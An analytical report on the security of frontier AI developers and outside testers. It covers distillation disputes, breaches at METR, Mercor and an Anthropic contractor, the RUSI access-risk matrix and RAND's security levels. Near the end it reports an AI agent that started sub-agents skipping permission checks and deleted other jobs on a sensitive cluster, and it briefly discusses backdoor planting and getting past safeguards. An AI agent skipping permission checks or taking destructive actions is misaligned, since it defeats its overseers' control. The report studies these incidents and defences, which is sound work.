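The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. Nobody involved objects to distillation itself, which the NSA, CISA and FBI call a legitimate and useful technique. American developers routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models.

The argument that distillation is theft rests on the value taken and the deception used. A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars teaching a model to reason, and a rival that uses false accounts to copy the result avoids much of that cost. American trade-secret law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. If a distiller uses deceptive prompts to extract reasoning that the developer keeps hidden, the developer has at least an arguable claim.

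The claim is much weaker for ordinary answers, because a company can hardly call something a secret when it sells it to millions of customers. The same law expressly permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it. Copyright doesn't help much either, because American law requires a human author, and OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights exist in the answers they receive.

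Those terms, however, forbid customers to use the answers to develop competing models. Breach of contract is therefore the simplest description, and fraud is a fair one where accounts were opened under false names. A contract claim would be hard to enforce in practice, because the party that agreed to the terms may be a reseller that disappears a week later, and an American company would have to collect damages in China.

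Defenders of the Chinese companies add that American developers trained their models on vast amounts of writing without the owners' consent. This is a good reason to be sceptical of the developers' moral indignation, but it does not make the use of false accounts legitimate. It suggests that both sides want strict rules to protect the products they sell but looser ones for the material they take from others.

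For national security, what the other side obtains matters more than the legal label. A distiller gets only a partial copy of what the developer already sells, and no foothold in its network. Grouping distillation with weight theft makes the record of attacks look much longer than it is.

### Why awareness is weaker than direction

The advisory says that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This means only that officials probably knew what the companies were doing.

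It would be surprising if the officials hadn't known after February 2026, since newspapers around the world had reported Anthropic's accusations. It would be more informative if they had known since late 2024, but the phrase doesn't specify when they found out, or whether they encouraged the campaigns, paid for them, chose what to copy or received anything in return.

International law makes a similar distinction. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a private group's conduct counts as the state's own if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that even American funding and training of the Nicaraguan Contras did not make the United States responsible for everything they did. A state that knowingly lets its territory be used to harm another state may have breached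 a separate duty, but that breach alone does not make the attack the state's own conduct.

In a case about Twitter, a Department of Justice complaint alleged that one defendant had acted in the United States in 2014 and 2015 "under the direction and control" of Saudi Arabia and of officials working for it. In 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter manager, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a foreign agent. The Department of Justice said he had worked to pass on users' information on behalf of the kingdom and its royal family. Prosecutors have not alleged that Alfozan acted under a state's direction, and the phrase about awareness does not amount to that allegation against the six Chinese companies.

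The best counterargument is that the line between company and state is less clear in China, where a 2017 law requires organisations to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Officials could therefore demand whatever a company has learned from an American model, even if they had not asked for it beforehand. American developers have good reason to worry about where their models' abilities end up. But the law is very weak evidence about who started the campaigns, because it does not show that officials used this power. The six companies were also competing fiercely with one another, which gave them strong commercial reasons to distil American models without being told to.

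### What the record leaves out

The known cases are probably not typical of state operations, because a careful intelligence service would leave fewer traces. Google caught Ding after he advertised his startup in Beijing. Whoever planted OpenAI's recorder left it behind a television, where staff found it within days. Distillation leaves millions of entries in the developer's records.

Victims also have reasons not to disclose an attack. An announcement may frighten customers and investors, attract lawsuits and reveal to the intruder what the company has noticed. Investigators sometimes ask a victim to keep quiet while they watch the intruder. The public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI because insiders talked to a newspaper more than a year later.

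A lack of recorded thefts is weak evidence that none occurred. If victims discover one state theft in five and disclose one in four of those, each theft has a 5% chance of becoming public. If there had been ten thefts, there would still be a 60% chance that none had become public (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). These rates are invented, but the real ones would have to be much higher before a lack of public cases became reassuring.

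There is also a bias in the other direction, because accusations that are useful to developers and officials are likely to get more publicity than their evidence deserves. Developers want help against competitors, and officials want support for their policies. Clayton used the announcement of Alfozan's arrest to praise the president's new "Super Intelligence Force", before anyone had tested the evidence in court.

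As of early December 2026, no developer or government is known to have publicly confirmed that a state stole a frontier model's weights. The best-known leaks of weights had other causes. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model.

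The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that Chinese companies have not obtained stolen Claude weights, since a company that had them would have less need to buy Claude's answers from resellers. But an intelligence service that stole the weights might well keep them secret from Moonshot and Alibaba.

The table lists the main cases, starting with those that have the strongest public claim of a link to a state or state-linked group.

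| Case | What someone took or tried to get | How it came to light | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation by six Chinese companies, from 2024 | Billions of tokens of answers from American models | Developers' complaints, then the US advisory | US agencies think the Chinese government likely knew |
| Emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Control of employees' computers | A tip to OpenAI | OpenAI suspected a China-based group |
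| Recorder at OpenAI, 2026 | Executives' conversations | Staff found the device | Prosecutors allege Saudi contacts but have not charged Alfozan as a foreign agent |
| Ding's theft from Google, 2022–23 | Designs for chips and AI supercomputers | Google investigated his uploads and his startup | Prosecutors charged intent to benefit China, and the judge found too little evidence |
| False applicants at Anthropic | Jobs at the company | Anthropic's securities filing | The quoted warning names no state |
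| Intrusion at OpenAI, 2023 | Employees' discussions of their technology | Insiders told The New York Times | OpenAI believed the hacker acted alone |
| Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI, 2026 | Proof of access to internal code | The researchers reported it themselves | None |

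## Recorded cases and risk studies of AI testers and suppliers

Several incidents in 2026 are evidence of how exposed AI testers and suppliers are. Thieves used a key belonging to METR, one of the best-known testers, and others took data from Mercor, which supplies training data to several frontier developers. A group of enthusiasts also reportedly used a restricted Anthropic model with a contractor's help. Nobody has publicly tied any of these incidents to a government.

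### Why a tester can be the easier way in

A tester that holds keys to unreleased models, hidden reasoning and confidential reports may work for several developers, so one break-in could expose secrets from all of them.

Testers presumably protect this material with far fewer people than a developer has. METR listed hiring a security lead among the changes it made after its incidents, but it was still planning to hire a full-time security engineer when it published its account at the end of August. Suppose a tester's files are worth a tenth as much to a spy as the developer's. The spy still gets a better return from the tester if breaking in takes less than a tenth of the effort and is as likely to work.

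Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents, first reported on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models under test got into real computer systems. Anthropic had left off the models' cyber safeguards for testing, and a misconfigured third-party test environment let them reach the internet. The mistake did not necessarily give outsiders access to the models, but it confirms that versions without safeguards run in environments where the developer depends on someone else's settings.

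### The key stolen from METR

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held an API key, a code that identifies the customer when a program uses a developer's models. The researcher had put the agents' control page on the public internet behind a Google login. AI had written the page's code, apparently with little human checking, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. For several days, anyone who found the page could give the agents instructions.

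METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked an agent for its key and installed a login key of their own so that they could come back. Over the next three weeks, they used about $600,000 worth of AI credits. METR lost no money because the developer had given METR the credits for free.

METR gives several reasons for not noticing. Its tests normally use huge numbers of tokens, and those of unreleased models produce so many spurious error messages that staff had learned to ignore them. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone when the developer was rejecting requests for exceeding a limit. METR also received no bill that might have alerted it, and it couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key, which the developer could presumably have fixed more easily than METR could.

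Once METR realised that the extra usage did not come from a test, it cut off the researcher's access, replaced the exposed keys and told the developer. An outside security firm, Calif, checked its findings, and METR concluded that the attacker had compromised nothing beyond the one key. It has since clarified its rules on putting METR keys or data on private machines, and researchers now need a security review before they put an app online. It also added spending alerts where it could.

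The damage was limited because METR keeps sensitive material away from staff who don't need it. This researcher had no access to unreleased models, so the stolen key gave access only to models that anyone can pay to use. A state would normally gain little from such a key. But developers expect safety testers to ask for dangerous things, so a spy using a tester's key might attract less suspicion than one with a false account. METR's description of the theft does not cover what the thief did with the models.

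### The attackers who probed METR in May

The second incident came closer to sensitive material. In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried lists of stolen passwords, scanned each new service that METR put online and sent deceptive messages to its staff. METR turned off nearly all its public services. It also suspended staff access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

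During the same period, METR's public website for reading transcripts (records of what models did in tests) had a bug that METR didn't know about. The website accepted queries to the database behind it. These were supposed to return only public data, but anyone who found the bug could have read unpublished results. The database should have held results only from non-sensitive models, but METR had accidentally included some from sensitive ones. METR took this part of the website down in its first response to the attack, then put it back a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher later found and reported it, and METR paid a bounty.

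The attackers had tried the same part of the website in passing, before METR knew about them, and did not try it again. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, work out which records mattered and download them without causing any error messages. METR considers this highly unlikely. METR is assessing an incident at its own organisation, and it showed its account to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes at their request. But it also volunteered embarrassing details, such as putting the faulty service back online, which makes the rest easier to believe.

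METR's four grades of data show how near each incident came to what a state would want:

| Grade, from least to most sensitive | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Published material | Nothing to steal |
| Unpublished results on public models, and keys to them | A thief used one key, and the May bug left unpublished results reachable |
| Hidden reasoning, outputs of private models, and keys to private or unsafeguarded models | Some outputs were reachable through the May bug, but METR believes nobody took them |
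| Confidential business information | No known exposure |

The May attackers appeared to be financially motivated, and METR did not connect them to a government. Both incidents show that a tester can have security gaps, but neither is known to be a state attack. The March thief got in by typing a request, so a state attacker could have done the same.

### LiteLLM and Mercor

METR's mistakes were its own, but a company can also lose data because of a mistake by its supplier's supplier. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI models from many companies.

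In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, trace the attack to Trivy, a program that LiteLLM used to check its own code for security problems. LiteLLM had not specified which version of Trivy to use, so it ran one that attackers had tampered with. Trivy ran in an environment that also held the passwords for publishing new releases. The attackers collected those passwords and used them to publish their own releases.

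The poisoned versions were available for only about 40 minutes. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) puts LiteLLM's downloads at 97 million a month, an average of about 90,000 every 40 minutes. Many of these would have been older versions, or repeated downloads by the same automated systems, so the number of victims was surely much smaller. The malicious code searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and API keys, and sent them to the attackers. Security firms attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP.

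One victim was Mercor, which pays doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, quotes Mercor as saying it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Yet Mercor was the first victim to officially confirm a breach, according to Hartman's (2026) *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, which listed the known damage on 1 April, a week after the attack.

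Mercor told affected people in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. A package that was online for 40 minutes therefore gave the intruder access for up to a week. In a statement on 25 June, Mercor (2026) said that the breach had affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, that the effect on customer information was also very limited, and that no employee data was affected.

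The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have much more, up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages. The Next Web, drawing on court filings and the hackers' claims, reported that about three terabytes of this were video interviews and identity documents. Mercor has not confirmed those figures.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A lawsuit filed on 1 April put the number of people exposed at more than 40,000, which is less than 1% of five million and could count as a very limited subset. The volume of stolen data is also a poor guide to its importance to AI developers, because video files are large and a description of a training method takes up almost no space.

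It is still unclear what the developers lost, which is the more important question. The Next Web, citing Wired, reported that the stolen data might show how Mercor's customers select and label their training data. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, and OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Mercor replied in June that many customers do this selection and labelling on their own platforms, so the breach did not affect it, and that all frontier labs had since increased their work with the company. That suggests Mercor reassured its customers privately, though they may also have had few other suppliers of the same size.

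TeamPCP and Lapsus$ are criminal groups, and public accounts do not link the Mercor breach to a state. However, Lapsus$ reportedly put the data up for auction. There is no evidence that an intelligence service bought it, but one could have done so without breaking into anything, and Mercor and the public might not have found out.

### The Mythos model and a contractor's access

The data stolen from Mercor may have contributed to a second breach within weeks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly. They had started on the day Anthropic announced it would release the model only to selected companies. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person, and The Next Web reported that the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

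*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed the model's online location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor. If this is right, fairly mundane information from one supplier helped the group gain access through another.

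Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access went any further. Bloomberg's evidence makes it likely that the group used the model, but Anthropic's statement did not confirm this. The word "leaked" in the headline is misleading, because the group reportedly used Mythos without taking a copy of the weights.

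David Lindner, head of information security at the company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online forum could get in, China already had. He was guessing, but his argument about the number of people with access is stronger. Anthropic had given about 40 companies access to the model, and Lindner thought thousands of their employees could probably use it. If 2,000 people had access and each had a 0.1% chance of letting an outsider in, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of them would do so.

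### What the RUSI study adds

The cases are too few and too varied to show which kinds of access are most dangerous. Hurel and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, tried to work this out by consulting 39 experts. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 with testers, developers, security specialists and officials. Google, which supported the project, is a frontier developer and so has an interest in how much access testers get, though the study asks developers to provide most of the technical protection.

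The study sorts the dangers into seven categories. An attacker might:

- steal the model, by copying its weights or by distilling it
- learn enough about how the developer built the model to build a similar one
- alter the model
- get past its safeguards
- find material that someone exposed by accident
- steal a tester's credentials
- keep using access that should have ended

Hurel and colleagues treat the use of a model to cause harm as a possible result of these.

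They also use three levels of access, AL1 to AL3, which correspond to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. AL2, for example, might include the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, or its raw reasoning.

The Access–Risk Matrix then combines the risks with more specific types of access. "High" means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means that it makes the attack meaningfully easier, and "low" that it contributes only a little. These are some of the ratings:

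| What the tester can do | Theft of the model | Altering the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read the answers | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| See test data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | High |

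Querying a model gets a medium rating for theft risk because it allows only distillation. Reading the internals gets a high rating because a thief could copy the weights. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change the internals the riskiest kind of access overall, because someone could plant a backdoor that stays in the model after they leave. The danger would be greatest if the developer later put the altered copy into a product. The developer can avoid this by giving the tester a separate copy and deleting it afterwards.

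Test results may describe which tricks defeat a model's safeguards, though the danger is less obvious than with weights because nobody can run a model from a report. People also share reports more freely than weights. METR's transcript database fits the high rating for accidental exposure well.

The matrix is useful as a checklist, but a developer can't use it to decide how much to spend on each risk, because it rates how much a type of access would help an attacker and leaves out how likely anyone is to try. The row for the tools and connections around a model also has no rating for stolen credentials, although the study counts API keys as part of that access and METR has had a key stolen. The study's table of protective measures has no entry for altering a model, even though the study rates the access that makes this possible as the riskiest. Some measures listed for other risks would help,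 such as isolating any retraining. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect others to revise them.

### Why testers need access that adds risk

A developer could avoid most of these risks by giving testers only black-box access, but the tests would be worse. Suppose a model does something dangerous in response to one prompt in 10,000. A tester who tries 1,000 typical prompts has a 90% chance of never seeing it. A tester who can inspect the model's internals may find signs of the problem without finding a prompt that triggers it. One who can retrain the model can also check whether it lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it.

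According to research cited by Hurel and colleagues, black-box testers may also misidentify why a model gave a certain answer. A developer that fixes the wrong cause will probably see the same failure again in another form.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commit to giving outside testers "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Where appropriate, this includes access to the model's internals and to versions without safeguards. The code does not define "sufficient", and Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for granting such access, so each developer negotiates terms with each tester.

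Every tester with deep access is another place to attack. As an invented example, if a developer and ten testers each had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, and the breaches were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 20%. That is ten times the chance with no testers, even though the developer's own defences are the same. A breach at a tester would usually expose less than one at the developer.

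Giving outside testers more access can sometimes improve security. A state might plant a backdoor in a developer's model, and the developer's own staff might miss it, or one of them might have put it there. An outside tester who can examine the model's internals has some chance of finding it. Limiting testers to black-box access protects the weights from theft but may leave the model more open to sabotage.

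### Testing inside the developer

One way to reduce the conflict is to embed testers in the company that builds the model. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR employees access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

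The main security benefit is that sensitive files can stay on the developer's systems. If METR had done all its work on unreleased models this way, its transcript database would probably have contained nothing sensitive. The arrangement would not have prevented the March theft, which involved a key to public models on a researcher's own server.

An embedded assessor is also a potential insider threat, because a state could bribe or threaten them. With bank-style access, they could reveal much more than they could with a few API keys. But a developer that already trusts a large staff adds little risk by admitting six more people if it vets and monitors them in the same way. The developer must then protect the tests with its own defences, which are also open to criticism.

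The harm to independence may be greater. The developer decides who gets a pass and can presumably end the arrangement, and assessors who share an office with the people they assess may come to see things their way. When evidence is redacted, readers can't judge whether it was a real secret or just embarrassing. A second outside body could help by reading the full report and checking that the redactions were justified. Embedding also suits organisations that can spare several employees for months, but it does little for a university researcher with one good idea for a test.

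### Enclaves and access that expires

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer where a program can work on data that nobody outside the enclave can read or copy, ideally not even the machine's operator. A tester could run its program on a model's weights inside an enclave and receive only the results. The developer could limit those results to, say, a few megabytes, which is too little to steal a model that fills terabytes. The tester could also keep its questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to pass.

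Enclaves protect weights better than knowledge, because a tester who studies hidden reasoning has to read it and can then remember or repeat it. Exploratory work is harder in an enclave because researchers often don't know in advance which results they will need. Enclaves also depend on hardware that a capable state may be able to break. RAND's experts thought such attacks were feasible for states but for almost nobody else.

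A simpler measure is to make access end automatically. Hurel and colleagues recommend keys that expire, regular checks on who still has access, and contracts that require testers to destroy data afterwards. If each of the ten testers in the example had deep access for only one month a year and kept nothing afterwards, the chance of at least one serious breach would fall from about 20% to under 4%. The real improvement would be smaller, because an intruder already inside a tester's network could wait for the month when the tester had access. Unlike most of the alternatives, expiry costs very little and doesn't make the tests any worse.

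### Shared standards

Hurel and colleagues also propose that developers and testers agree on joint security standards, and that developers assess a tester's security before granting access. Joint standards would spare testers from meeting different demands from each developer, and would make it harder for developers to use vague security concerns as an excuse to keep awkward testers out.

METR's experience suggests that certificates should be treated with some caution. Before the incidents, it already had a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an auditor checks whether an organisation's security controls are suitably designed on a particular date. Such an audit is not meant to discover that a researcher will later put a key on a personal server. A useful standard for testers would therefore have to cover what staff do, for example by requiring alerts on unusual use of a key and regular penetration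 tests by outsiders.

The security standard for testers should also depend on their level of access. A tester that only asks questions of a public model does not need the same defences as one that holds model weights, and imposing the same rules on both would drive out small organisations without making anyone much safer. A very strict standard might leave only two or three approved testers, which would know the whole industry's secrets and be obvious targets for a foreign intelligence service.

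### Who should pay

Hurel and colleagues assign every technical measure in their table to the developer and most of the other measures to the developer and tester jointly. They do not settle who should pay for the tester's share. If a security specialist costs $300,000 a year, five would cost a tester $1.5 million a year. A small non-profit might have to give up several researchers to pay for them, while the same sum is about 0.2% of what a developer would spend on an $800 million training run.

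There is a good case for making developers pay for testers' security, because they own most of what a thief would take from a tester and they benefit from the testing. However, a tester may hesitate to criticise a company that pays for its security, and the company could threaten to stop paying after a bad report. Free credits already create a milder form of this dependence.

Governments could pay instead, or extend to testers the free security services that some of them offer to critical companies, whether or not the law treats testers as critical. The public has an interest in honest tests and would bear much of the harm if a dangerous model were stolen. But taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should protect the secrets of some of the world's richest companies. A common fund would probably be the best compromise. Each developer would contribute according to its size, and an independent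 body would distribute the money, so no single company could punish a tester by withdrawing its contribution. The body would still have to decide which testers to protect, and developers would probably want a say in that decision.

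## How large the gap in defences is: security reviews and the companies' own reports

The developers that would pay into such a fund also have security weaknesses. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Anthropic had conceded in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could keep out the most sophisticated state hackers. The reviews graded the companies on a scale that RAND published in 2024.

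### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each security level (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker it should stop. The researchers used their list of attack methods to decide which defences belong at each level. If the experts gave a criminal syndicate more than a 20% chance of using a method, the researchers put the defence against it in SL3 or lower. If the experts gave only states that much chance, the defence went in SL4 or SL5.

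| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor logins, access logs, ordinary commercial security products | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept on servers and off laptops, hardware security keys, outside reviews, a bug bounty | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Weights reachable only through restricted software, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, elite outside testers | 2 |
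| SL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, a ban on unauthorised devices, security staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, protection equal to that for Top Secret material | 8 |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Confidential computing, which appears at SL4, means running the model inside a secure enclave.

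The step from SL3 to SL4 is large because a state may hold many zero-days at once. A company at SL3 can rely on software to raise an alarm when somebody copies too much data, but an intruder with the right zero-day might switch the alarm off. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose machines at the most critical points, so the limit on copying data has to be built into the hardware. A device that can physically pass only a few gigabytes a day cannot pass more, even if an intruder takes over the server behind it.

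If each layer of defence stopped half of all intruders, and the layers were independent, a quarter would get through two layers, 6% through four and 0.4% through eight. Real layers often share administrators, suppliers and passwords, so one bribed engineer might get past several.

RAND says that SL4 can "likely" stop most routine state operations, but only that one "could plausibly" claim as much for SL5 against top-priority ones. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the details of SL3 and the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A finding that a company is at SL3 is therefore more reliable than any prediction of what SL4 would achieve.

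### What has changed since 2024

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". In June of that year SecurityWeek reported that the necessary measures could take five years, which would mean 2029, and about half of that time has passed.

Most of the work so far is still at the planning stage. The fullest plan is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft by members of the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit, founded in March 2025, has brought in about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from frontier developers. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on things that developers can't add quickly, such as buildings, chips and a system for vetting staff.

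It describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Within the network, the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and digitally signed code can run. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop a thief from sending the weights out even if every other defence had failed. Someone would have to carry anything larger out on an encrypted drive.

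This last rule could be burdensome, because developers may want to train one model across several sites, which means constantly sending large updates between them. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training might be infeasible, and speculate that the updates could be carried on storage drives once a day. They are also unsure whether any long-distance link can be made safe from a leading state, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned.

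The hardware isn't ready either. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, though it was not yet fit for production. By March 2026, commercial AI chips offered some confidential computing features. But according to the draft, the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depended on a separate processor in the host machine, and chip makers' security promises excluded attacks by someone with physical access to the hardware. New chips take years to design, so a developer that wants better protection in 2029 has to ask chip makers for it now.

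### Levels for know-how

A restricted program can let engineers use a model without copying its weights, but researchers can't improve a training method without understanding it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore drew up a separate set of insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) in July 2026, matched to the same five attacker classes.

The first two levels are ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal labels for sensitive information, divided networks and a programme to detect insiders. ISL4 and ISL5 add sealed and shielded workspaces, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communications. A company first needs suitable protection for its weights and then adds the insight measures, but the two levels need not match. A company that thought spies were mainly after its weights might reasonably protect them at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

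Compartmentalisation, which means dividing people, documents and systems so that few employees know a whole method, matters most at the higher levels. In an open group of 60 researchers, any two can compare notes, which makes 1,770 possible pairs. Splitting the group into six closed teams of ten leaves 270. A spy in one team would then learn roughly a sixth of the work, but 85% of the original pairs could no longer tell each other what they had already tried.

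The example exaggerates the loss, since most pairs of colleagues never have a useful idea together. Still, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more sharply with productivity for methods than for weights, because protecting methods restricts daily work rather than access to one guarded file. They leave each company to judge whether the protection is worth it.

### What the December reviews found

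Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same grade, but *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report.

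Brianna Rosen, a former official who worked on the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, agreed to be named and said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between how the companies talk about risk and what they spend on security. RAND thanked her as one of the experts who contributed to its 2024 study, so she knows the scale well but is not a fully independent source.

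"Just below SL3" could mean several things. The levels are cumulative, so a company is strictly at SL2 whether it lacks one SL3 measure or twenty. But RAND did not intend its lists as a compliance test and accepts that a company may reach the same protection by another route. RAND also considered five settings in which a company has to protect a model, from training to running it on a customer's own machines. A developer could be at SL3 in its training cluster but at SL2 where researchers experiment with finished models.

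Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt a precise grade. An outside assessor can read a company's policies, study its known incidents and interview people who have worked there, but can't check whether an alarm goes off when someone copies a large file. The grade could be too low, because companies keep some of their best defences secret, or too high, because an outsider may credit a company with a control that exists on paper without knowing that half the servers lack it.

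But the objection does little to rebut the headline. SL3 is meant to stop criminals and insiders, so a company that met all its requirements would still not claim to be safe from a determined state. Anthropic and the reviewers can really only disagree about whether Anthropic's defences are good enough to stop a criminal syndicate or a dishonest employee.

Other outside estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay, put frontier companies at roughly SL3. In a talk published as *Security*, the lead of the SL5 Task Force said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A company that did this had not met even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. She expected the practice to fade. These estimates are less independent than they look, because the people who make them work in a small field, use the same scale and probably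 talk to some of the same insiders.

### Anthropic's August report

Anthropic's own assessment is in a 186-page risk report published on 14 August 2026. The company uses its own scale, the AI Safety Levels. In May 2025, it set out how it would meet the third level, ASL-3, which covers both the security of a model and the safeguards on its use. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

A security commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises its appendix on model weights. ASL-3 protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who use new chains of zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard.

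Anthropic's exclusion of state attackers is narrower than it first appears. Neither Salt Typhoon nor the SVR hackers who broke into Microsoft needed a new chain of zero-days to get in. Attacks like these fall between those Anthropic says it can stop and those it says it can't, and a state would naturally try the simpler methods first.

The exclusion of insiders covers more people than it appears to. Anthropic's 2025 policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the people best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so on this point Anthropic's own description of its defences supports the reviewers' verdict of "just below".

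The report lists ten controls:

- limits on how much data can leave
- approval by two people for access to weights
- a list of the only programs allowed to run
- hardware security keys
- checks that a device is authorised
- restrictions on where cloud storage can be
- fresh logins every hour for powerful cloud accounts
- division of the network into separate parts
- central monitoring for unusual activity
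- refusal of sensitive operations from unapproved locations

RAND lists hardware keys as an SL2 measure, two-person approval as SL3 and a strict list of permitted programs as SL4. Anthropic is evidently not working through the levels in order, and a company with a few SL4 measures may still lack some at SL3. Outsiders know the names of the ten controls but can't judge how well they work, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and did not say which six. It had a good reason, since a list of weak points would help a thief.

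Anthropic also gives three reasons to expect the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, so there are more places to attack. Models are improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more capable. And as developers tighten checks on customers and make distillation less useful, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. The campaign against distillation, if it succeeds, would therefore push a determined rival towards a worse crime.

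### What a company can miss about itself

Anthropic can inspect its own systems, but it can report only what it has noticed. The August report includes several things that Anthropic noticed late.

The largest gap was that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for the people who rate Claude's answers for outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says this lasted eleven months, and that *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* downgraded a safety verdict the company had given itself in February. According to the risk report, the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught. About 50,000 people had access without the filters, and only the contractors had vetted them. Anthropic later checked the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

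This was a failure of safeguards on use and did not expose any weights. It matters here because the February assessment was presumably honest but still wrong, and a security control can also fail without anyone noticing.

A second incident came closer to the weights. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, it started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and nobody was monitoring any of them. One deleted many other jobs, which is how people found out. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm it. If the agent had copied something instead, no missing jobs would have alerted anyone, though a separate network alarm might have caught it. Anthropic has since blocked this way of skipping the permission checks, but it still does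 not monitor every employee's AI use on sensitive clusters.

The report also gives new details about unauthorised use of Mythos. In April 2026 workers at data-labelling contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key that gave access to the model for about two weeks. This is probably the breach that Bloomberg reported that month. Anthropic says it shut the workers out within 90 minutes of learning about the access, and that nobody reached the weights. That response was quick, but the two weeks are a better measure of how long an intruder could have worked.

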